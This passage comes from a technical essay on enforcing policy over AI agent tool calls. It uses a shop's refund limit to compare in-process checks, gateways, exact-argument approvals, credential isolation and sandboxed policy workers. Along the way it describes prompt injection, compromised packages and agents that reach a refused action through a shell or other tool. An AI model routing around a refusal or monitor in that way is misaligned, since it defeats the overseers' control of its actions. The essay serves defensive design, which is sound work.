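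The toolkit can still be useful to the shop. Microsoft (2026) presented refund fraud prevention as a sample scenario in May, with governance running "in the same process" as the agent. Rules like these can stop a misled model from paying out too much, but they can't stop the receipt package.

### What programming languages have promised

The developers of several programming languages state fairly bluntly in their documentation whether they promise any separation within a process.

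A Python dataclass is a class that mainly holds named values. A developer can declare it frozen, so that assigning to one of its fields raises an error. Python's documentation describes this as emulating immutability, because truly immutable Python objects aren't possible. Like a `frozendict`, a frozen dataclass would catch the stray conversion to cents, but hostile code in the same process can bypass it about as easily as it can bypass a frozen policy engine.

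Since version 3.8, a Python program can register an audit hook, a function that Python calls on events such as opening a file, importing a module or starting another program. The hook can stop the operation by raising an exception. Audit hooks resemble a reference monitor, but according to Python's documentation they are unsuitable for a sandbox, because malicious code can trivially disable or bypass hooks that a program adds from Python. For security-sensitive hooks, the documented minimum is to install them from C before the interpreter starts, and to remove or closely monitor any module that allows arbitrary changes to memory. Python's developers had earlier disabled `rexec`, a module built for restricted execution, in version 2.3 because of security holes they couldn't readily fix.

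Freezing objects more thoroughly would not turn Python into a sandbox either. *Adding Deep Immutability*, a discussion of deep freezing for Python, describes a proposal that leaves some things unfrozen so that importing modules keeps working, and makes everything changeable again while the program shuts down. Those exceptions are sensible in a tool for concurrent programming, but a boundary against hostile code would need a defence for each one.

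Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, has a module called `vm` that runs a script with its own set of global variables. The Node.js documentation states that the module is not a security mechanism and tells developers not to run untrusted code with it.

Java made the most serious attempt to restrict untrusted code within a process. Its Security Manager dates from the 1990s, when browsers downloaded small Java programs called applets and ran them on people's computers. In its later design, the runtime checked the chain of function calls behind each attempt to open a file, and normally required every caller in the chain to have permission. A downloaded applet couldn't get around this by calling a trusted library to open the file. Java's developers deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17, released in 2021, and permanently disabled it in Java 24, released in March 2025. They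 left the remaining interface to be removed in a later version.

They gave practical reasons. Developers rarely used the Security Manager to secure server programs, it had long ceased to be the main protection for client programs, and it took a lot of effort to maintain. Java's experience therefore shows that confining code within a process is a lot of work, not that it is impossible. The permission checks ran all through the standard libraries, and each new feature had to take them into account. Developers who wanted to confine an agent framework's plugins in the same way would have to do this work for a language that was never designed for it.

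Hermetic can block a Python program from accessing the network or starting other programs, and its "seal" option prevents the program from simply uninstalling these restrictions. Yet Hermetic's *AI Policy* tells users to put a hostile agent inside a container or virtual machine as well, advice that would suit agent frameworks too. It describes the tool's purpose as "loud failures for poorly-behaved agents, paired with a real sandbox for hostile ones".

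### How hostile code gets into the process

Developers can install hostile code unknowingly, through a package they already use. In 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that many agent developers used to call models from different providers through one interface. Backdoored builds were on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, for three hours. In that time, people and automated systems downloaded them about 47,000 times, according to figures that Kodathala takes from the company Beam AI.

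That is roughly 260 downloads a minute. The number of downloads isn't the number of victims, because one organisation's build system may download the same package many times, and some copies probably never ran. But compromising a library of this kind is dangerous, because a host application that imports it to reach its model runs it in the process that holds the policy code, the snapshot and the payment key. The shop's developers might not have chosen the library themselves, since a framework can install it as a dependency.

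A package that passes review can still add hostile code in a later release. Kodathala also describes postmark-mcp, a package that shipped 15 clean releases before its publisher added code to exfiltrate email. An MCP server often runs as its own process, without direct access to the host's memory, but a library could turn hostile in the same way. Pinning exact versions and delaying upgrades would protect many applications from a bad release that is available for only three hours. It wouldn't help if the hostile code had been there for months.

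Attackers can also use hooks to run their own code. In a vulnerability reported as CVE-2025-59536, an attacker could plant configuration in a code repository, and a popular coding agent would execute it when a developer opened that repository. The attack used hooks that the agent provided so users could add their own code. A company that lets each shop upload its refund rules as a program is choosing to run outside code.

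### Why a misled model is a different attacker

The shared-memory problem applies to code that runs in the process, but most worries about agents concern a model that proposes the wrong action. A model that can only fill in a tool call's arguments cannot write to the host application's memory.

The shop's model returns only text, which the parser turns into plain data. An attacker who has planted instructions in a customer's message may control every character of the arguments, and can set the amount to 4000.00 or put a page of threats in the order number field. These arguments don't change the limit of 50.00, the snapshot or the comparison. Against this attacker, a check inside the host application can be tamper-proof in Anderson's sense, even though it shares its memory with hundreds of packages.

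This protection is valuable because models can be misled. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios based on documented agent failures, and the models that were fully evaluated had refusal rates from 38% to 100%. The comparison with 50.00 works the same way whether or not the model has been fooled.

The reply holds only while arguments remain data. That stops being true if a tool passes an argument to Python's `eval` function, which executes text as code, or if a parser has a bug that lets carefully shaped input corrupt memory. It also stops being true if a file tool can overwrite the policy code, though the change may not take effect until the next restart. Whether the check can be defeated therefore depends heavily on what other tools the agent has.

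| What the model can do | What its output can become | Can an in-process check hold against a misled model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in arguments for fixed tools | Strings, numbers and lists | Yes, if every route to the tools passes through it |
| Run code in the host's process | Code with access to the check itself | No |
| Run shell commands under the host's user account | A separate program with access to the host's files | Not reliably |
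| Install plugins that the host then loads | Somebody else's code in the host's process | Only until the plugin loads |

If a code interpreter runs in the host's process, a misled model can run hostile code there. The tool's argument is a program, and whoever planted the instructions that misled the model can influence what it does. The policy code can read the program before it runs and might reject one that mentions the payment library, but no general method can determine what every possible program will do. The mutation check is even less useful, because the hostile program can reach the interpreter exactly as the model wrote it. An interpreter on the model provider's servers doesn't create this problem, because its code runs outside the host's process.

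Commands started from a shell normally run in their own processes, so they don't share the host application's memory. But they usually run under the same user account, and they often inherit the environment variables where many applications keep their keys. A command might therefore read the payment key or edit the policy file without touching the snapshot. This weakness let the command-line agents' shell tool carry out a write that their file tool had refused, without any hostile code in memory.

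A plugin installer gives the model less freedom because its argument is only a name. But if the name belongs to a hostile package, the host downloads and loads that package. The policy code can prevent this by checking the name against a list of approved plugins before installation. Once the plugin is running, it has the same access as the receipt package.

A capable model can find one of these routes without planted instructions. Ona's account of Claude Code involved no adversarial prompting, and Anthropic has observed that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down. A model with a shell may treat a refused call as an obstacle and try another way to do its task, while one with only `refund_order` and an order lookup may have no other way to try.

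Kodathala takes a stricter view in the *aiAuthZ* paper, arguing that defences running within the agent's process share a trust domain with the attacker, who influences that process through the model. This goes too far, because influencing the arguments doesn't give the attacker control of the process. A customer who writes a complaint influences what the shop's host application does, but still can't change the number 50.00. The paper also argues that a permission system inside a compromised process "is compromised along with it", which is right once hostile code is running.

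The paper's own test with two agent programs doesn't settle this disagreement. Kodathala left the programs' built-in shell, file and web tools switched on alongside an external gateway, and the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. The policy check failed even though it ran outside the process, because the model had another route to the action. This is a failure of complete mediation, which can happen wherever the check runs.

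In practice, Kodathala's rule may still be the safer default. Many agents have a shell or an interpreter, and developers can easily add one to those that don't. If a developer gives the shop's complaints agent a tool that runs Python inside the host application, perhaps to chart late deliveries, the refund limit is no longer reliable against a misled model, even though the policy code hasn't changed.

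## Moving the policy check into a separate process or service

The shop can protect its refund limit from the receipt package by moving the policy code, the payment key and the function that pays refunds out of the host application and into a second program with its own process. Developers usually call this program a gateway or a proxy. The package can then no longer write to the policy code's memory, but it can still send messages to the gateway, so the gateway has to treat every message as possibly hostile.

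### One refund through a gateway

The refund for the broken lamp now takes five steps:

1. The host application sends the gateway the proposed call, `refund_order(order_id "4471", amount 40.00)`, together with the signed token that the customer received at login.
2. The gateway parses the call into its own memory, checks it against the tool's schema and from then on uses only that copy.
3. It verifies the signature on the token, which tells it who the customer is, and looks up order 4471 in the shop's database.
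4. The policy code confirms that the order belongs to this customer, that nobody has refunded it yet and that the amount is at most 50.00.
5. The gateway pays the refund with the payment key, which only it holds, and returns the result to the host application.

In step 2, the gateway needs to keep its parsed copy because two programs can parse the same text differently. A JSON object can contain the same key twice, as in `{"amount": 40.00, "amount": 4000.00}`. Many parsers keep the last value, but some keep the first. If the gateway checked 40.00 and then forwarded the original text, it could cause a refund of 4000.00.

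Step 3 is needed because the model, or hostile code in the host application, can put anything in the call. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that treats the call as untrusted data and takes the facts for its policy from the authoritative database, so a planted note that the customer has already approved something has no effect. Similarly, in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a customer's tier comes from a signed token, which the model can't manipulate, but the order quantity comes from the model, so the policy has to restrict it.

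Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, is stricter about identity. The user's software signs every message with a secret key. The signature covers a hash of the message, a timestamp, and a nonce (a random number that the gateway accepts only once). By default, the timestamp must be less than 300 seconds old. Each tool call must include the ID of the latest verified message in its session. The gateway ignores identity claims in the message text, so writing "I am the owner" in a shared chat doesn't help an attacker.

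With either method, hostile code in the host application can still use a customer's token or message ID while that customer is chatting to propose calls the customer never wanted. The gateway generally restricts such code to calls the policy allows, not to calls the model made. Suppose the model proposes a call for 40.00, and the receipt package changes the amount before the application sends it. The gateway denies the call if the new amount is 4000.00, but 48.00 is within the limit, and the gateway has no record of the original amount. The shop could catch this change by comparing the amount with the order's price in the database.

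### Approvals for exact arguments

Some refunds need a person's approval, and the service that collects it may not be the one that pays. In that case, the gateway can issue a short-lived approval for the paying service to check. Suppose the model proposes a refund of 60.00 and an employee agrees. The approval needs several fields:

| Field | Misuse that it prevents |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash of the tool name and arguments in canonical form | Using the approval for a different call |
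| Customer and session | Using it for another customer |
| Nonce | Using it twice |
| Expiry time, perhaps five minutes away | Using it next week |
| Signature made with a key that the host application can't read | Forging an approval |

The host application passes the approval and the call to the paying service. On the way, the receipt package changes 60.00 to 4000.00. The paying service hashes the arguments it is about to use, gets a different hash from the one in the approval, and refuses to pay. Unlike with the mutation check, the package can't reach the comparison or the signing key.

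In a simpler design, the gateway keeps the whole call and gives the host application only a reference number, so the application has no arguments to change. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill built such a gateway in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). It writes the approval request from the stored call, the user's phone signs the call's hash, and the gateway executes only what it stored. In 27,108 scripted trials and 609 attack pairs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, this stopped both substitution and replay, while approvals that covered a whole run or session allowed them every time. The researchers also found that in four of the eight agent runtimes where they could measure it, a hook, a stored history or the program resuming the run could change what was executed after approval.

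The approver also needs an accurate description of the call. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as automated approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent described its own action and 98% when the gateway wrote the description from the actual call, although they refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how often the shop's employee would notice a wrong amount. Attacks that sent many approval requests to a simulated human approver still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, so the gateway should limit how many approval requests an agent can make.

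An approval can also become outdated, for example if the customer gets the refund by phone while the employee is deciding. *LEANGUARD* ties each confirmation to the current state of the relevant records as well as to the exact call, so a change to the order invalidates it. The system also records a reservation before it runs the tool, which prevents a single-use operation from running again while its outcome is unknown. This helps when the payment company's reply never arrives, because the refund may have gone through and a retry could pay it twice.

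The policy should still apply after a person approves a call. In *Agenra*, a protected call has to pass the ordinary rules and use up a permit for its exact arguments. If the shop lets employees approve refunds of up to 200.00, the gateway should still refuse an approved refund of 4000.00.

### Why the payment key has to move as well

If the shop moves only the policy code into the gateway, that code is protected, but the payment key stays in the host application's memory. The host application is supposed to stop when the gateway returns "deny", but the receipt package can still use the key to send the refund, with or without requesting a verdict first.

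aiAuthZ has this weakness by default because it returns a verdict and leaves the agent's runtime to execute the call. Kodathala proposes several remedies, starting with the weakest. A command-line tool can search the runtime's configuration for built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. An operator can put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. Or the gateway can keep the secrets, so that the agent refers to a key by name and the gateway fills in the value after authorising the call.

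Keeping the key in the gateway is the strongest remedy because it doesn't depend on finding every route out of the host application. With network rules alone, hostile code may send the key through an allowed address to an attacker, who can then use it from another machine. If only the gateway has the key, a direct request to the payment company fails. The shop still has to look for other ways to trigger a payment, such as an old script with its own key or a tool that can write to the payment queue.

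Moving the key also requires replacing it, since copies may remain elsewhere. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security architecture for agents in healthcare, reports that an audit found credentials in shell start-up files, world-readable configuration files and workspace files. In its design, a separate container beside each agent adds the key to outgoing requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the container, subject to its rate limits and list of permitted destinations, but can't copy the key. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) applies the same idea to remote logins as well as web requests, and presents a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

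Developers who use Microsoft's toolkit have to arrange this themselves. Microsoft says the toolkit doesn't manage the credentials agents hold, and gives the example of an agent that receives an email token for one task and still has it during the next.

The gateway also needs a way to recognise the agent, and a long-lived password would be one more secret that an attacker could steal. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, use short-lived tokens that work only for the program that received them. They compared their authorization broker with a default runtime they had built to represent common practice. The broker blocked all four kinds of attack they tested, each of which succeeded against the default runtime. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions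 through the broker and all 8,100 without it.

However, a stolen token did work when the attacker could also present the victim program's identity, which code inside that program can usually do. Such tokens therefore protect against theft from another machine, but not against the receipt package, which can use the host application's token where it is.

### Proxies and sidecars on the same machine

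The smallest change is to put the check in another process on the same computer. Chinaei's monitor, ARM, is a local MCP proxy. It offers the agent the same tools as the real tool server and forwards a call only if the call passes four layers of checks. The enforcement code is about 910 lines of Python, short enough for a careful reviewer to read in full.

ARM keeps a record of denied calls because a denial can reveal information. If the monitor refuses to open a protected file, a misled agent may infer that the file exists and mention this in an email. Chinaei ran three attack scenarios, including this one, against ARM and a simpler version that checked only whether an argument had appeared earlier in the session. ARM blocked all three attacks, and the simpler version blocked none. Each scenario was designed to need a feature that only ARM had, so the results show the features work but not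 how often ARM blocks legitimate calls. ARM could block some because it treats the next call after any denial as suspect. If the shop's agent was denied 60.00 and tried again with 50.00, ARM could block the corrected call too.

Chinaei assumes that every call goes through the proxy, and describes this as an operational condition that code alone can't guarantee. The proxy also needs its own user account, with its policy and keys in files that the agent's account can't read or change. If the two share an account, code in the agent's process may be able to stop the proxy, edit its policy file or attach a debugger to it.

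A sidecar is a helper container that runs beside the main one. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, groups the two in a pod. mosiddi describes a pod with OpenClaw in one container and Microsoft's toolkit in the other, communicating over the pod's internal network address. Running the toolkit in a separate container doesn't make the context that the agent's container supplies, such as the number of earlier tool calls, any more reliable.

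Containers in a pod share an IP address, so an ordinary Kubernetes network policy can't allow payment traffic from the sidecar while blocking it from the agent. The shop has to rely on keeping the key in the sidecar, where the agent can't read it. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source agent platform that runs tool servers in sidecars with their own files and processes, and gives each secret only to the container that needs it. The containers normally still share the machine's kernel.

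### Gateways on another machine

A company can also rent the gateway. AWS announced such a service on 3 March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. Policies are attached to a gateway between the agent and its tools, so a security team can change them without touching the agent's code. The service also logs every enforcement decision, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* places this kind of enforcement at the fourth of five maturity levels. At the lowest level, the agent relies on its own reasoning to decide what it may do.

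AgentCore policies are written in Cedar, a language without loops, which makes them easier to analyse. Software can prove, for example, that a policy permits every request or that a proposed change would make it more permissive. The gateway also leaves out of the agent's tool list any tool that the policies would always deny. As AWS says, all this applies only to traffic through the gateway.

An example policy from AWS shows why the source of each fact matters. It permits refunds below 500 dollars and forbids them more than 90 days after the order date, but it reads that date from the tool call's input. Unless the application fills in the date itself, a misled model could supply a recent one. The shop's gateway avoids this by looking up the order.

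aiAuthZ runs on a host for which the agent has no credentials. In Kodathala's tests, none of the dangerous calls that the models attempted got past it, although Kodathala points out that this follows directly from a policy that denies those tools to the caller. A comparison on nine case studies of agent failures is more informative. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked arguments but not the user's identity blocked four. In the other five, an attacker used a tool that the owner was allowed to use. A check that can't tell the two people apart has to allow both or refuse both.

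The benefit was smaller on AgentDojo's banking tasks. No attack succeeded against either model even without the gateway. The gateway blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% for both models.

These tests don't show that running the check on another host made a difference. The attackers controlled text, not code in the agent's process, so an in-process check with the same rules and verified identities should have blocked the same calls. Kodathala leaves a direct comparison with in-process defences to future work. The main reason to use a separate host is therefore the argument from shared memory, which is strong enough without an experiment.

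### Checking the tool's response as well

A permitted call can still return data that the agent shouldn't have. For example, a lookup of order 4471 might include an employee's private notes about the customer. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a trusted boundary between the agent and its tools that checks traffic in both directions. The boundary can narrow a query before sending it, then remove records and fields from the response. The tool's credential stays behind the boundary. The data's owner sets the maximum access, which the agent's developers can restrict but not extend.

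The evaluation used a simplified version on 71 tasks with mock copies of Jira and ServiceNow, two business systems. It included 3,621 trials with four models. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, both groups of agents had six data-handling rules in their prompts. The failure rate was 57.6% without the boundary and 0.2% with it. With each family of related tasks weighted equally, the estimated reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

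The prompt rules cut exact disclosures in final answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but the share of trials in which protected data reached the model fell only from 55.1% to 52.1%. Having another model review the answers didn't prevent this access either, because the tools had already run.

The boundary also lowered task completion from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy would deny or hold for approval, and the scoring still counted those requests as work to complete. The share of trials in which agents did the allowed work without exposing protected data, as graded by a model, rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. The tasks were chosen so that the policy would usually have to intervene, so these figures don't predict how many ordinary requests it would block.

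Millstone and colleagues make their guarantees conditional on five assumptions:

1. The platform sets the agent's identity, and every request and response passes through the boundary.
2. A call with no matching permission fails, and the policies stay fixed while the boundary evaluates it.
3. When the boundary combines the agent's query with the policy's, the result satisfies both.
4. Any change to a write request really makes it more restrictive.
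5. Outside facts are trustworthy, and a call held for approval can't change or run twice.

The third assumption failed during the test. In 116 trials, a mock system mishandled the combined query, and in 65 of them it returned results from a broader search. Excluding all 116 trials changed the estimated reduction only slightly, to 40.5 points. The fourth assumption matters for refunds. Some payment companies refund the full price when a request omits the amount, so removing a suspicious amount from the shop's call could increase the refund.

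Hiding a value doesn't always keep it secret. In four trials, the agent worked out a protected email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. The experiment also didn't test the full approval process. The researchers' production system ties each approval to a hash of the request, the approver and the policy version, but the released version they tested can only hold a call without executing it.

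### Delay and outages

Moving the check usually adds little delay compared with the time the model takes. The published figures measure different things:

| What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|
| Policy evaluation in one process, Microsoft | Under 0.1 ms |
| Network round trip in a distributed deployment, Microsoft | 1 to 10 ms |
| One broker decision, Dantuluri and Sundi | About 0.0026 ms |
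| One aiAuthZ decision, Kodathala | At most 0.03 ms |
| All four layers of ARM, Chinaei | Under 1 ms |
| Policy lookup in a competing cloud service, quoted by Kodathala | 53 ms (median) |
| One model call, Kodathala | 1.1 to 12.5 seconds |

Microsoft's 0.1 ms is the full overhead of an in-process check. A network round trip takes 10 to 100 times as long, or 1 to 10 ms. Even 10 ms is less than 1% of the fastest model call in the table, and an agent that makes 20 tool calls would spend at most 0.2 seconds on round trips. The aiAuthZ and broker figures cover only the decision, so a remote deployment would add network time to them.

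Denials may add more time than the checks themselves because the model has to try something else. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor whose median decision time was below 1 ms. On customer-service tasks, the monitor increased the median running time by less than 7%. In a test with information-flow rules, running time increased by 35% to 104%, partly because of extra model calls after denials.

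Outages are a bigger concern for the shop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a central gateway is simpler to operate and audit but is also a single point of failure. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The shop has to decide whether refunds stop during those minutes (failing closed) or continue unchecked (failing open). For payments, failing closed is nearly always better, since a customer can wait an hour for a 40.00 refund. If refunds fail open, an attacker can bypass the limit by overloading the gateway.

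When the gateway holds the payment key, refunds fail closed because nothing else can pay them. When it only gives verdicts, the result depends on how the host application handles a timeout, and that code may not have been written carefully. The gateway's configuration can also make it fail open. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, allows every call if no policies are loaded. A simple test after each deployment is to propose a refund of 4000.00 to a copy of the gateway that uses a test account and confirm that the gateway rejects it.

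Running several copies of the gateway reduces outages but complicates single-use approvals. If each copy keeps its own list of used nonces, an attacker can use the same approval once with each copy. Kodathala therefore requires all copies to share one store for nonces and rate limits, which also has to stay available.

### Deciding inside the agent's process as well

Some developers argue that the decision belongs inside the agent's process. *Secure Agents*, a post on the developer site dev.to, describes an employee who asks an HR agent to cancel a contract. A policy server refuses because the contract is worth more than $10,000 and needs a manager's approval. But the agent receives only the web error code 403, assumes the procurement system is broken and tries three times before apologising. The employee reports an outage, although every system was working.

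The post's solution is to evaluate the policy in a hook, which can return a readable reason to the model. The hook already has the user's roles, the session and other context, which a separate server has to receive over the network. In the post's tests, the same Cedar policy gave identical verdicts on six cases in two agent frameworks.

A policy check outside the agent's process can also give readable denials, because the gateway can send its reason in the response, as aiAuthZ does. The monitor that Palumbo and colleagues tested also returns structured feedback after a denial, and average task success with it rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The problem in the post's example is mainly a badly designed error message.

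Detailed reasons can also help an attacker, as ARM's file example showed, so Millstone and colleagues return only an opaque failure. The shop can decide whether to give a reason based on what it would reveal. Telling a customer that refunds above 50.00 need approval does no harm, but saying that order 4472 belongs to somebody else confirms that the order exists.

A better reason to keep some of the work in the agent's process is access to context. Palumbo and colleagues add code to the agent framework that reports messages, tool calls and results to their monitor. The monitor can then block an email that depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file, even though the email call alone doesn't show that connection. For web requests, the monitor can also add the credential on the server side. But the researchers have to trust the reporting code, and hostile code in the same process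 could falsify its reports.

The shop can get most of both advantages by checking twice. A hook in the host application first checks the call against the refund rules. If the model proposes a refund of 60.00, the hook returns a message that an employee has to approve it. If the hook allows a call, the gateway checks it again using its own facts and pays only if the call passes. *Secure Agents* likewise pairs its hook with a separate service that holds credentials. The two checks can load the same policy file, which makes contradictory results less likely.

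The gateway can use context from the host application to make its verdict stricter, but never more lenient. If the application reports suspicious text in a customer's message, the gateway can ask for a person's approval. If the application reports that a manager has already agreed, the gateway should ignore that claim unless it also receives a valid approval. Hostile code could leave out the warning about suspicious text, so the gateway's ordinary limit has to be one the shop could accept without that warning.

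Checking twice can also help the shop detect a problem. If a refund of 4000.00 reaches the gateway even though the hook should have denied it, either the hook has outdated rules or something in the host application has bypassed it.

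## Sandboxing the agent, its tools or the policy code

A gateway keeps the payment key away from the host application, but the gateway's policy code still runs in the same process as the key. This is fine if the policy is ten lines of code that the shop wrote itself. But suppose a company hosts agents for many shops and lets each one upload its refund rules as a program. Running those programs in the gateway's process is dangerous because any of them could read every shop's key. The company needs to run them in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks, system calls and secrets the code inside it can reach.

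### The direction of isolation

A sandbox protects what is outside it from the code inside but does little to protect that code, so its effect depends on whether developers sandbox the agent, its tools or the policy code.

| Code in the sandbox | What the sandbox protects | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, with the host application and its packages | The machine, and any policy code and keys kept outside | Policy code in the same sandbox |
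| A tool | The host application and the machine | The data and access that the tool needs for its work |
| The policy code | The application, its keys and the proposed call | The verdict |

If the shop moves its whole host application, including the policy hook, into a virtual machine, the receipt package can no longer reach the shop's other computers. It can still change the refund limit as easily as before, because the package and the limit are both inside the virtual machine. If the shop sandboxes only the policy code, an uploaded policy program can't read the payment key, but the receipt package in the host application can still falsify the program's verdict. To protect code from the machine that runs it, developers need hardware-protected memory.

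Most people who use coding agents run them without a sandbox, according to anecdotal evidence in *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for such agents on macOS.

### A separate process with the same access

An easy first step is to run the policy code in a second process under the same user account. The policy code then can't directly access the host application's memory, and a crash in it doesn't bring down the host.

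However, like a command that an agent starts from a shell, the second process can still use the host's files and network, and it may inherit the payment key through environment variables.

On Linux, the policy process can also inherit the payment key through memory. Forking gives a child process a copy of its parent's memory, so if the host has already loaded the key, the child has it too. The host should instead start the policy code as a fresh program, with no environment variables and none of the parent's open files or connections. That removes the inherited secrets, but the process can still read the key from disk if its account has permission.

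### A confined policy worker

A confined policy worker is a small process that runs policy code on one proposed call and has almost no access to anything else. The hosting company could check a refund with one in eight steps:

1. The host parses the proposed call and takes a snapshot, as it would for a mutation check.
2. It starts a fresh worker with no credentials and two pipes (one-way channels between processes), one for input and one for output.
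3. Before loading the uploaded rules, the worker gives up the network, all writable files, and all readable files except its own program, its libraries and the rules. It also gives up the ability to start other processes. The kernel enforces these restrictions until the worker ends.
4. The host sends a JSON copy of the arguments, together with any facts the rules need, such as the price of the order.
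5. The rules run and write a verdict to the output pipe. If the worker exceeds its limits, perhaps 64 MB of memory and 200 milliseconds, the host or the kernel stops it.
6. The host reads a few bytes at most and ends the worker.
7. It accepts the reply only if it exactly matches a known verdict, and treats anything else as "deny".
8. If the verdict is "allow" and the call also passes the host's own limits, the host runs the tool from its snapshot.

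The host has to treat the reply in step 7 as untrusted input, so the parser should be as simple as possible:

```python
VERDICTS = {b"allow": "allow", b"deny": "deny", b"ask": "ask"}

def read_verdict(reply):                # at most 16 bytes from the pipe
    return VERDICTS.get(reply, "deny")
```

Python's `pickle` format would be a poor choice for the reply, because loading a pickle in the host can run code that the pickle's author chose. The risk is easy to overlook because Python's standard `multiprocessing` module uses pickles to pass results between processes.

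Developers don't have to build these restrictions themselves. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux tool that applies most of them without administrator rights. It uses Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a process restrict its own access to files and network ports, and seccomp, which filters the process's system calls (its requests to the kernel). The developer lists the folders a program may read and connects that program to others with pipes. In ten tests, the permitted actions worked and the forbidden ones failed, including attempts to exceed a process limit and a 64 MB memory limit. The tests confirm that the rules take effect, but they were fixed cases, not a search for ways around the sandbox.

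The memory limit needs more care when the policy's author may be hostile. Sandlock counts the memory a program requests, which Wang and Zheng consider good enough for buggy code. They regard cgroups, the kernel's own resource limits, as stronger against deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's memory.

Refund rules are easier to confine than most code because they need the same access every time. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that older techniques work well when the limits are fixed, as with a library that makes no system calls, reads only its input and writes only to a bounded buffer. Tools are harder to confine because the access they should have can change. For example, a tool that publishes code needs the network, but it shouldn't have it when the folder contains a secret key.

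### What a confined worker can still get wrong or leak

The uploaded rules can't change the refund. If they convert 40.00 to 4000.00 in place, they alter only their own copy, which is lost when the worker exits.

Uploaded rules can still return the wrong verdict, such as "allow" for every call, because of a bug or because their author wants them to. If the shop that uploaded the rules also pays the refunds, a wrong verdict mostly harms the shop itself. If the hosting company could be liable, it needs its own limit outside the worker, as in step 8, so that uploaded rules can make the result stricter but never more lenient.

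The verdict can also leak information. Each verdict is one of three options, so it carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the host includes the customer's 16-digit card number in the input, 34 verdicts would in principle be enough to pass the number, which is about 53 bits, to somebody who can see them. The best protection is to leave the card number out, since no refund rule needs it. The time a worker takes to answer can also carry information, unless the host always waits the same amount of time before acting.

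A free-text reason is a much wider channel, because one sentence can hold the whole card number. The reason may also go to the model, where text from a hostile author could plant an instruction. The host can avoid both problems by accepting only a reason code from a short list and supplying the wording itself. Wang and Zheng note the same limitation in Sandlock's pipelines, where the sandbox restricts what a program can reach but a compromised program can still shape the data it passes on.

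A worker that stays alive between calls could collect data about many customers and leak it later. Starting a new worker for each call prevents this and can be quick. Sandlock can prepare a process once and then fork confined copies of it. In one measurement, 1,000 forks took about 530 milliseconds. The prepared process must never have held a secret, since every copy would inherit it.

Reusing sandboxes is common where their users trust one another. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the AI company DeepSeek runs code for training its agents. For short tasks such as compiling code, the platform reuses containers prepared in advance and makes a "best-effort" attempt to clean up after each task. Reusing containers this way would be risky for refund rules from competing shops, because anything the cleanup missed could reach the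 next shop's program.

### What each kind of sandbox has to trust

The worker's restrictions hold only if the software or hardware that enforces them works correctly. Different kinds of sandbox rely on different software or hardware.

| Sandbox | What the host has to trust | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| System-call and file rules, such as Sandlock | The host's kernel, and Sandlock's supervisor | 6 ms |
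| Container, such as rootless Docker | The host's kernel and the container software | 300 ms |
| WebAssembly module | The WebAssembly runtime and every function it offers the module | No new process needed |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | gVisor, and the part of the host's kernel it uses | 200 ms |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The processor, the hypervisor and the emulated devices | 100 ms |

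The times come from a comparison by Wang and Zheng, who benchmarked only Sandlock and ordinary Docker, so the other times are best taken as rough.

**Kernel rules and containers.** A container uses kernel namespaces to give a program its own view of files, processes and networks, and cgroups to limit its resources. But the program still sends its system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the machine. As *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts it, "a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them." Sandlock also depends on the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine when customers who may attack each other share a computer.

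**User-space kernels.** gVisor is a program that handles most of a container's system calls itself, so the host's kernel receives far fewer of them. *Caging the Agents* describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and made sequential file reads about 20% to 40% slower. A policy worker opens no connections and reads few files, so these delays would have little effect on it.

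*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the security of Docker and gVisor by counting the vulnerabilities published over ten years. It found 37 for Docker, five of them with severity scores above 9 out of 10, and one for gVisor. This is weak evidence by itself, because Docker has far more users and features, and researchers have probably spent more time looking for bugs in it. The better argument for gVisor is that it exposes less of the host's kernel.

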